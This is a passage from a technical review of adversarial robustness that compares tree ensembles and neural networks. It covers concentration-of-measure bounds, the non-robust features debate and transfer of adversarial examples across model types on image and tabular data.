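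Andriushchenko and Hein also trained trees on altered examples, but used an ℓ∞ attack to make the examples. For 2s and 6s, this reduced the robust test error at a limit of 0.3 from 89.6 to 15.1 percent, so altered examples do help when they match the norm of the test. Their own method reached 3.8 percent. Many thresholds in the trees trained on altered examples stayed close to 0 or 1. An ensemble can evidently have such thresholds and still resist most attacks, perhaps because those splits have little influence on the total score.

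*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to data on phishing websites. It uses Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's score, to alter training examples by up to 0.3, then adds the altered examples to the training set, enlarging it by a quarter. Retraining XGBoost on the combined set raised its robustness index against Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755, close to a random forest's 0.769. The paper attributes the gain to a smoother division of the input space. But Square Attack both generated the added examples and served as the test, so the retrained trees may have learned to resist this particular search. Measuring exact distances to the boundary before and after retraining would show whether it had moved.

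## Concentration of measure: what holds for every classifier

Robust training moved the boundaries of tree ensembles away from the data, but there may be a limit to how far any training can move them. Concentration of measure would set such a limit for random forests and neural networks alike, because the argument doesn't depend on the type of model. In some high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. If a classifier's errors form such a set, almost every input lies close to an error.

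### One percent error in 784 dimensions

For Gaussian data, a theorem shows how close most points are to such a set. Suppose that each of $n$ features varies independently around zero, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong and $\mu$ its probability. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum for the share of points within an ℓ2 distance $r$ of $E$:

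$$P\left(d(x, E) \leq r\right) \;\geq\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + r/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. If the error rate is 1 percent, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −2.33. Setting $r = 2.33\sigma$ makes the right side $\Phi(0)$, so at least half of all points lie within 2.33σ of an error. At least 99 percent lie within 4.65σ.

These distances do not depend on $n$, but the typical length of an input does, because it grows like $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

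| Features | Typical length of an input | 2.33σ as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8σ | 82% |
| 784 | 28σ | 8.3% |
| 3,072 | 55σ | 4.2% |

The inequality becomes an equality when $E$ is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a plane. A plane 2.33σ from the centre cuts off 1 percent of the points in any number of dimensions, because only a point's position along the direction perpendicular to the plane matters. Any other error set containing the same share of points has at least as many points within a given distance of it as the half-space does.

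### Theorems that start from an error

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which a classifier must tell whether a point in $n$ dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. It proves that if a model is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average ℓ2 distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. With 500 dimensions and 1 percent error, this quantity is about 0.10.

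They then trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points, yet a gradient search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Across 60 models of three designs, the distances were all close to the theoretical maximum for each model's error rate.

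However, errors on this task are avoidable. A simple network whose units square their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly when given unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The theorem therefore explains why a rare error lies close to most points, but not why the model makes errors.

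*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that the argument works in any concentrated space. Suppose that at least half of the points were farther than $b$ from every error. Concentration means that almost all points lie within $b$ of this half. If the errors outnumber the few exceptions, at least one error lies within $b$ of a point in this half, which contradicts the assumption.

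Their theorem covers ℓ0 changes to data with independent features, whatever the distribution of each feature. If the error rate is 1 percent, a standard inequality they use implies that changing 65 of 784 features is enough to turn at least half of the inputs into errors. With 8 features, the same calculation gives 7. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the theorem does not apply directly to images of digits.

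*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extended the Gaussian result to spheres and to a broad family of distributions, including Gaussians that vary more in some directions than in others. For a class with natural variation $\sigma$ and error rate $\mu$, accuracy under attack falls rapidly once the attacker can move an input by more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\mu)}$. This distance is $3.03\sigma$ for an error rate of 1 percent and $5.26\sigma$ for one in a million, so making a classifier far more accurate raises it only modestly.

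### Theorems that need no error

Other theorems apply even to a classifier that never errs on ordinary data, a distinction that *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes in its survey of earlier work. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that each image is the output of a smooth function $g$ applied to $d$ independent standard normal numbers, as in some neural networks that generate pictures. Suppose that moving the input of $g$ by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, and that the classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class. The share of images whose label changes within a distance $\eta$ is then at least

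$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is 83 percent. If the images are scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt{d}$, $2L$ is a small change whenever $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial examples, whatever types of model they are.

Because this theorem covers every way of dividing up the images, it applies to people too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator of this kind. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) instead explores what such universal bounds would mean for human vision.

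Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose $n$ pixels lie between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in a cube. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then a random image from it is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of another label with a probability of at least

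$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this exceeds 99.9 percent, although the cube's diagonal is 28 units long for 784 pixels. But $U = 1$ describes pure noise, and real classes are much more compact. If a class evenly fills a cube with sides half as long, $U$ is $2^{784}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 9.3, a third of the diagonal. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, which makes the density infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to each image in such cases, but the density would still be enormous.

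### The norm used for trees

Researchers have mostly measured the adversarial distances of trees in ℓ∞, where these theorems are weakest.

| | Data | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | points on a sphere | ℓ2 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated distribution | the norm in which it is concentrated, such as ℓ0 for independent features |
| Dohmatob | Gaussians and similar distributions | ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
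| Fawzi and colleagues | outputs of a smooth generator | any norm in which the generator is smooth |
| Shafahi and colleagues | classes of limited density in a cube | ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0; weak in ℓ∞ |

A decision stump shows why ℓ∞ differs from ℓ2. Suppose the data is Gaussian with 784 features, and the stump errs only on the 1 percent of inputs with $x_1 > 2.33\sigma$. The other 783 features don't affect its output, so half of the inputs are at least 2.33σ from an error in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. That is a large change to a single feature. A linear model with the same error rate but equal weight on every feature has a typical ℓ∞ distance of only 2.33σ/28, or 0.083σ. Any upper limit on the typical ℓ∞ distance that holds for every classifier must therefore be at least 2.33σ, though the distance for a particular model can be far smaller.

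Dohmatob also states a much stronger ℓ∞ result, in which the critical distance is divided by the square root of the number of features. The stump is a counterexample. For 784 features and 1 percent error, the result implies that ℓ∞ changes of 0.22σ reduce accuracy to at most 1 percent, but the stump would still be right on 98 percent of inputs. The derivation converts ℓ2 to ℓ∞ by dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives the smallest possible ℓ∞ size of a change with a given ℓ2 length, but the bound needs the largest.

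Dohmatob's experiment on MNIST uses the ℓ∞ norm. As the permitted change grew, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 98 percent, slowly at first and then abruptly. He takes this as a sign that concentration may affect real data. The evidence is weak, because any model whose adversarial distances cluster around one value would produce such a curve.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weak in ℓ∞, and report that some sets in the cube come close to it, so a better proof could not improve it much. For ordinary boosted trees on MNIST, the average distance to another label was 0.014. Even in the favourable case of ten equal classes that fill the cube evenly, their sharper formula guarantees only that about 6 percent of points lie within that distance of another label.

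Vulnerability in ℓ∞ can still be unavoidable on particular problems. In an example that Dohmatob takes from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, one feature matches the label 70 percent of the time, and many weak features each have mean $\eta$ in one class, mean $-\eta$ in the other, and standard deviation 1. Any classifier with 99 percent accuracy on this problem has at most about 2.3 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of $2\eta$. This happens because the classes are so close in ℓ∞ that such a change can give the weak features of one class the distribution they have in the other.

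### Errors in random noise

Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, but we do know the distribution of an image with added Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this to relate adversarial distance to ordinary mistakes on noisy images. If a linear model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the clean image lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the boundary. For noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 percent, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the clean image, about 24 times as far.

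They compared this formula with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 percent error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. Adversarial examples were therefore about as near as the networks' errors in noise would suggest, although the attack gives only upper bounds on the distance.

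The isoperimetric inequality limits how far most noisy copies of an image can be from an error, for any model, including a tree ensemble. If 1 percent of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The estimates for five networks were already close to this limit, so noisy images could become much more robust only if the networks made fewer errors in noise. The inequality does not limit the distance from the original clean image to an error, because that image is a single point. A network trained to resist attacks on MNIST became more robust to small changes without improving in noise, and Ford and colleagues explain that its boundary does not resemble a plane.

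Ford and colleagues tested only neural networks, and there are two reasons why trees might not follow the linear formula:

- The formula can underestimate the distance. In the earlier ensemble of 100 stumps, with 70 features at 0.05 below thresholds of 0.1, an attacker has to push 21 features across. This takes an ℓ2 change of 0.23. Noise with $\sigma = 0.055$ causes 1 percent errors, from which the linear formula would predict a distance of only 0.13.
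- It can also overestimate the distance. Suppose a tree gives the wrong label only where one feature lies between 0.50 and 0.51, and an input has the value 0.49. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors in about 4 percent of copies, which would put a linear boundary 0.18 away. The error is actually 0.01 away.

Trained trees would be straightforward to test. The boosted trees that separate 2s from 6s have an average exact ℓ2 distance of 0.182, and a linear model at that distance would have a 1 percent error rate at a noise level of 0.078. An experimenter could measure the trees' error rate at that noise level, then make the same comparison for individual images. Because the solver computes exact distances, this test would not rely on upper bounds as the network experiment did.

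### How concentrated are real images?

The theorems about errors can explain a model's vulnerability only if its data are concentrated enough. One way to show that they are not is to find a set that contains 1 percent of the data but lies far from most of the rest. Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by cutting off 1 percent of the digits along the direction in which the images vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. A classifier that was wrong on exactly this set would therefore have 1 percent error and an average distance to error of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7 percent error, the average distance was 1.3, so concentration leaves most of the network's vulnerability unexplained.

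Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees provide a similar example in ℓ∞. They make few errors on the 2s and 6s in MNIST, and less than 4 percent of these digits are within 0.3 of an error. If the digits were strongly concentrated in that norm, most of them would be near an error, even though there are few.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues turned this kind of search into a general method. Among all sets that contain at least a given share of the data, it looks for the one with the fewest points nearby. This estimates the greatest robustness possible for a classifier whose error rate equals that share. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value, and applied the method to several image datasets under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches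 among half-spaces, the best possible shape for Gaussian data.

A defender of the concentration account can object that such sets look nothing like the mistakes of a trained model. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no machine-learning model produced their set. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) responds to this kind of concern by adding a condition on how uncertain the labels in the set are. Fewer sets then qualify, which can only lower the estimate of the greatest possible robustness. But this changes the explanation, because the limit then depends on where classifiers tend to make mistakes as well as on geometry.

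The limit that Fawzi and colleagues derived is also far above measured robustness. They estimated it for two datasets and compared it with the distances at which trained networks' decisions change. Each figure in the table is the distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a share of typical image length.

| Dataset | Theoretical limit | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.36 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
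| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |

The highest figure for CIFAR-10 comes from an adversarially trained network, and the limit is still 50 times higher. Fawzi and colleagues report a much smaller gap when they measure changes to the generator's input instead of the image. On SVHN, the limit is then 0.016 and the networks reach about 0.006. They suspect that their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes the limit for images too high. The true limit may therefore be lower, but ordinary training on CIFAR-10 still falls well short of what is possible, since the adversarially trained network does much better.

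The theorems of Gilmer, Mahloujifar and Dohmatob do not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is possible when the classes are well separated. If the two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearer class makes no errors on the data, and no change smaller than $r$ alters a correct decision. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that this classifier exists and can change its score gradually. The two spheres are separated in this sense, because a boundary midway between them is 0.15 from each.

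A learning algorithm may still fail to find such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that human vision proves accurate and robust image classification is possible, but not that a model can learn it from data. The concentration account is more plausible as an explanation of why a few remaining errors do so much damage than as a claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

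### One limit for very different models

A limit shared by all classifiers cannot explain why some are easier to fool than others on the same data. For Gaussian data, the upper limit on the median distance depends only on the error rate. In the comparison by Kantchelian and colleagues, it would be 2.88σ for the random forest, which had an error rate of 0.20 percent, and 2.17σ for the linear models, which had an error rate of 1.5 percent. The limit would therefore allow the forest to be more robust than the linear models, but the forest was easier to fool than either of them.

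The arrangement of errors can account for such a reversal. Fawzi and colleagues compare a plane through the centre with a checkerboard that divides space into boxes with sides of length 1 and alternating labels. Both assign each label to half of the points. In 100 dimensions, their formula implies that more than 99 percent of points on the checkerboard lie within 0.05 of a different label, compared with 4 percent for the plane. Concentration sets an upper limit on the adversarial distance for the checkerboard, and the many boundaries between boxes keep the actual distance far below it. A trained ensemble is far from a perfect checkerboard, but it also divides space into many boxes.

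Shafahi and colleagues separate the limit from the effects of training by enlarging digits with copied pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with photographs. They prove that the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks again became easier to fool on the larger images, and they attribute this to weak training. After adversarial training, the ℓ2 change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. They suspect these adversarially trained networks are close to the limit.

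They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of features. Networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs vary in more complex ways, which lowers the limit on robustness. If they are right, concentration may matter more for photographs than for the digits and tabular data on which researchers usually test trees.

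Concentration of measure gives only a weak limit on datasets with few features. With 8 features and the 3.5 percent error rate of ordinary boosted trees on cod-rna, the Gaussian limit is 1.81σ, or 64 percent of an input's typical length. The average ℓ2 distance to the trees' nearest adversarial example on this dataset is at most 0.059, with features scaled from 0 to 1. For the limit to be that low, a typical feature would need a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is possible only if a few extreme values stretch the scale.

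## Non-robust features and transfer between trees and networks

According to the non-robust feature account, adversarial examples come from the data. Small changes to the input can disrupt some predictive patterns, and training for accuracy does not penalize a model for using them. Trees and networks trained on the same data should therefore learn some of the same patterns, and an input altered to fool one should often fool the other.

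### Useful and robustly useful features

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function $f$ that turns an input into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is broader than the usual sense for trees, where a feature is a single input variable. Here it could also be a measure of how furry an animal looks, or the output of a whole tree. With labels $y$ of −1 or +1, a feature's usefulness is

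$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,],$$

the average of the product over ordinary data. Its robust usefulness is the same average after the worst allowed change to each input:

$$E\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right].$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive value for the first and a negative value for the second.

Two stumps illustrate the difference. Suppose half the inputs are positive and an attacker can move each variable by 0.05. For positive inputs, $x_1$ lies between 0.51 and 0.54, and for negative ones it lies between 0.46 and 0.49. The value of $x_2$ is 0.9 for 80 percent of the positive inputs and 20 percent of the negative ones, and 0.1 for the rest. Each stump outputs +1 if its variable is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise.

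| | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Fall in Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump on $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Stump on $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The stump on $x_1$ is always right, but every input lies within 0.04 of its threshold, so the attacker can make it always wrong. The stump on $x_2$ is right 80 percent of the time, and no change of 0.05 affects it. An ordinary tree splits on $x_1$ and stops, because each side then contains only one class. Boosting would choose the same split in every round, because it always fits the next round's targets exactly, so neither model would use the robust variable, $x_2$.

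*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* applies the distinction between robust and non-robust features to splits, citing Ilyas and colleagues. In its example with ten data points, ordinary tree training selects a split with a usefulness of 0.6 and a robust usefulness of −1, while the robust split scores 0.4 on both.

For trees, the same variable can give a robust or a non-robust feature, depending on the threshold. In the earlier example, a pixel is 0 in fifty 6s, 1 in forty-nine 2s and 0.02 in the last 2. A stump with its threshold at 0.01 has a usefulness of 1, but a robust usefulness of −0.02 under changes of up to 0.05. A stump at 0.51 scores about 0.98 on both. This case fits boundary proximity just as well, so the feature account has to add the claim that the fragile patterns also predict the labels of new data.

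The definitions alone do not establish this, because a classifier's own decision is a feature. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and its accuracy under attack is $r$, its decision has a usefulness of $2a - 1$ and a robust usefulness of $2r - 1$. (Scaling makes no difference when the classes are balanced.) For Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary boosted trees on 2s and 6s, these values are 0.99 and −0.79. Any accurate model that fails on more than half of the attacked inputs therefore uses a non-robust feature by definition. Such a feature explains the failure only if it exists in the data independently of that particular model.

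### One fragile pattern in two types of model

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a problem with two normally distributed classes, which have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, which gives a large weight to any variable that varies little within a class. The attacker's limit is the same for every variable, however little it naturally varies. They attribute vulnerability to the mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the distance suited to the data, which accounts for how much each variable varies.

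Suppose $x_1$ has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while $x_2$ has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two variables are independent within each class, the best linear score is $x_1 + 40x_2$. A decision tree with one split would choose $x_2$, which separates the classes better. An attacker who can move each variable by 0.2 has the following effect:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
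|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Stump on $x_2$ | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Stump on $x_1$ | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The linear classifier and the stump on $x_2$ share no mechanism. The linear classifier responds to every small change and has a constant gradient, while the stump has a single jump and zero gradient on either side. The same attack works on both because both rely on $x_2$. The worst change for the linear classifier moves both variables towards the other class, which is also the worst change for the stump, so the attack transfers completely.

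The example proves that a shared cause of this kind is possible. Whether real images and tables contain such patterns is an empirical matter.

### Learning from wrong labels

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 or on a restricted version of ImageNet.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to another one.
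3. They made a small adversarial change so that the network assigned the image to the target class.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target class. A dog that the network now took for a cat was labelled "cat", though people still saw a dog.
5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
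|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. When a rule sets the targets, the visible content misleads the new network. If the rule turns dogs into cats, a network that learned what dogs look like would label ordinary dogs as cats. An accuracy of 43.7 percent therefore means that the adversarial changes contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes. The second network could not have learned to recognise ordinary images from changes that only exploited quirks of the first.

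In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training image. The adjusted images should contain mainly what the robust network uses. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, training gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. They concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset, not only of how a model is trained.

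They also linked the relabelled images to transfer. They trained five network designs on images altered to make a ResNet-50, a standard image network, predict target classes set by a rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This would be expected if some designs pick up the ResNet-50's fragile features better than others.

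### Disputes over the relabelled images

Preetum Nakkiran replied in the online journal Distill with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Ilyas and colleagues report that he constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples can therefore exist without any predictive pattern behind them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. They also take the result as support for their account of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer also lacked predictive patterns for a network to learn.

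Gabriel Goh raised two further objections in the same journal. The first is that an adversarial change may also add small amounts of the target's robust features, which a new network could learn from. He found that this leakage gives a little accuracy when the targets are random. Leakage is less likely to explain the network's accuracy when a rule sets the targets, because the robust features then point mostly to the wrong class.

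His second objection is that a feature can satisfy the definition even if its fragile part contains no information. Suppose $r$ is ±1, matches the label 80 percent of the time and cannot be altered, while $n$ is ±1, is unrelated to the label and is easy to alter. The combined feature $(r + n)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of 0.42, which an attacker can lower to −0.28 by always setting $n$ to the wrong sign. The feature therefore meets the definition of useful and non-robust, although the attacker has changed only noise. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the relabelling experiment rules out this case as the whole explanation. If it were, a network trained on relabelled images would learn to rely on $n$, which is uninformative on ordinary images, and its test accuracy would be poor.

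*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, accepts that the patterns are more than noise in one training set, because they help predict the labels of new images. It attributes their strangeness to human limits, such as lower visual acuity or an inability to grasp fine detail spread across a whole picture. The essay also discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images, so the patterns may be at least partly visible to people.

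A stronger challenge is whether the features are useful for anything except predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust images by matching a network's internal responses, as in the companion experiment. They then trained networks on these images in four ways. One used labels. In the other three, networks learned without labels to match altered versions of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. To measure what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal features and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

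On CIFAR-10, the robust images preserved at least 79 percent of the original accuracy under all four methods, while the non-robust images preserved as little as 31 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, non-robust images preserved 65 percent under training with labels but only 14 percent under training to remove noise. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning. They also question the robust images, because networks trained on them without labels had little robustness against AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, and even the network trained with labels had only limited robustness.

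These results weaken the claim that non-robust features capture something essential about the images. They are weaker evidence against a shared cause of vulnerability in trees and networks, because random forests, boosted trees and ordinary image networks all learn from labels. Any of them could learn a shortcut that predicts labels if they can represent it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names superposition as the cause in its title. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and can interfere with each other. Trees have no hidden units in which features could overlap, so if superposition makes networks vulnerable, the vulnerability of trees needs another explanation. The same is true if large gradients make networks vulnerable.

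### The same experiment with trees

Ilyas and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment only on networks, so it remains unclear whether fragile patterns in the data also explain the failures of trees. To test this, an experimenter could use the leaf search to alter each training image until a boosted ensemble assigns it to a target class, relabel it with that class, and train a new ensemble on the altered images. If the new trees could classify ordinary images, the changes must have contained real patterns; otherwise, the changes probably exploited accidental boxes in the first ensemble.

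Devos and colleagues found that adversarial examples reach unusual combinations of leaves. Both accidental boxes and non-robust features would produce such combinations, so the finding does not distinguish between these possibilities. An image of a 2 that is given the non-robust features of a 6 still has the robust features of a 2, and few training images have both.

A second version could train trees on images altered to fool a network. Success would be strong evidence that both types of model can use the same fragile patterns. Failure would be harder to interpret, especially on MNIST. Background pixels in an ordinary digit are exactly 0, and an adversarial change gives some of them small positive values that depend on the target class. A tree could identify the target class using thresholds near 0.01 without learning anything that applies to ordinary digits. This is Goh's second case, in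 which the trees learn from a fragile signal that is absent from the original data. Photographs would avoid the uniform background, but trees that test single pixels classify photographs badly.

### Transfer between model types

Transfer is a more direct test because it compares models trained separately on the original data. In the 2014 account, networks share adversarial examples because they all resemble the same linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute transfer to shared non-robust features, which nonlinear models can also use.

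Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between five types of model trained on 50,000 MNIST digits: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They made adversarial examples for each model and gave them to all five.

The decision tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47.20 and 89.29 percent of the examples, depending on which model they were made for, while the network misclassified between 0.82 and 38.27 percent. Examples made for the network therefore fooled the tree more often than examples made for the tree fooled the network. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the tree 87.42 percent of the time and the support vector machine 91.43 percent. The nearest-neighbour classifier, like the network, resisted most examples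 made for other models.

However, the sizes of the changes differed greatly. Those made for the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine had an average ℓ1 size of 11.5 percent, while those made for the tree averaged 1.05 percent, because Papernot and colleagues could not adjust the tree attack to match. An example that moves less is less likely to cross another model's boundary, so the weak transfer from the tree may be due more to the size of the changes than to the features involved.

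In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues queried each model for labels and trained a network to imitate its answers. With the method that used the fewest queries, the imitations matched the other four models on about 77 to 83 percent of test digits, but matched the tree on only 48.62 percent. They suggest that the tree's lack of a gradient may explain this. Whatever the reason, high transfer to the tree does not imply that it computes nearly the same function as a network.

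### The missing comparison with random changes

The high rate of transfer to the tree is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks, because an easily fooled model will misclassify many altered inputs even if the changes have nothing to do with the features it uses. Papernot and colleagues moved pixels by up to 0.25 for the network and logistic regression. The average exact distance for the ten-digit boosted model in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 0.014, about 18 times less. That model was not the tree in the transfer test, but the comparison gives an idea of how large the changes were for a model of this kind.

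Ordinary trees on MNIST often have thresholds close to 0, which makes this problem worse. Suppose a tree tests whether a background pixel is below 0.01, and a random change moves each pixel up or down by 0.25, with values below 0 reset to 0. Every background pixel that moves up fails the test, so about half of these tests change their result, even though the random change doesn't depend on the tree or the digit.

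Castiglione and colleagues measured this effect for a direct attack, not for transfer. On their salary forest, random changes reduced accuracy almost half as much as the smoothed attack did. If examples transferred from a network had reduced accuracy as much as the random changes did, the result might have looked like evidence of shared features.

Measuring transfer properly requires random changes of the same size as a control. If a share $T$ of the transferred examples fool the model and random changes fool it on a share $R$ of the same inputs, only the excess $T - R$ is evidence of a shared cause. In the earlier two-variable problem, the attack on the linear classifier makes the stump on $x_2$ wrong 97.7 percent of the time, while moving each variable up or down by 0.2 at random makes it wrong 48.9 percent of the time. Half of the apparent transfer therefore comes from the stump's fragility,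 and the other half from both models using $x_2$ in the same direction.

The random changes used as a control should alter the same variables as the attack, by the same amounts, and randomise only the direction of each change. Trees ignore many variables, so if the control matched only the overall size of the change, an attack might seem to transfer well merely because it concentrates on variables that every model uses.

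A second alternative is that the change makes the other class truly more likely, so two accurate models should both change their decision. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) looks for realistic changes to a loan applicant's data that would alter a neural network's decision, and offers them to the applicant as explanations. On average over 100 repetitions, 86.1 percent of these changes also altered the decision of a random forest with 100 trees. But a change meant as useful advice may well alter an applicant's real credit risk, so the high figure does not show that the models share a defect.

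### Transfer on tables

The fullest recent comparison of trees and networks is *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, by Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025). They attacked seven conventional models and two large pretrained ones on three two-class datasets: credit applications with 28 variables, web addresses with 63, and intensive-care patients with 186. Each attack had to follow rules that keep the altered data realistic. The attacks combined gradient steps with a genetic search against networks, but only the search could work against trees. Djilani and colleagues then tested the examples made for each model on all the others.

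The table shows the results for a random forest, XGBoost and RLN, one of five networks designed for tabular data. Each figure is the percentage of positive inputs that the model still classified correctly.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Attacked directly | Examples made for RLN | Examples made for the forest | Examples made for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 7.8 | – | 39.2 |
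| Credit, XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 42.1 | – |
| Credit, RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | – | 40.3 | 30.3 |
| Web addresses, forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 76.3 | – | 78.8 |
| Web addresses, XGBoost | 97.4 | 16.3 | 57.0 | 63.0 | – |
| Web addresses, RLN | 94.4 | 10.6 | – | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| Patients, forest | 49.3 | 11.0 | 46.9 | – | 33.6 |
| Patients, XGBoost | 80.4 | 35.7 | 70.7 | 72.3 | – |
| Patients, RLN | 77.5 | 60.9 | – | 77.5 | 76.4 |

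On the credit data, examples made for the network fooled the forest far more often than examples made for the forest itself did. The direct search on the forest must have missed many adversarial examples that the network's gradients helped to find.

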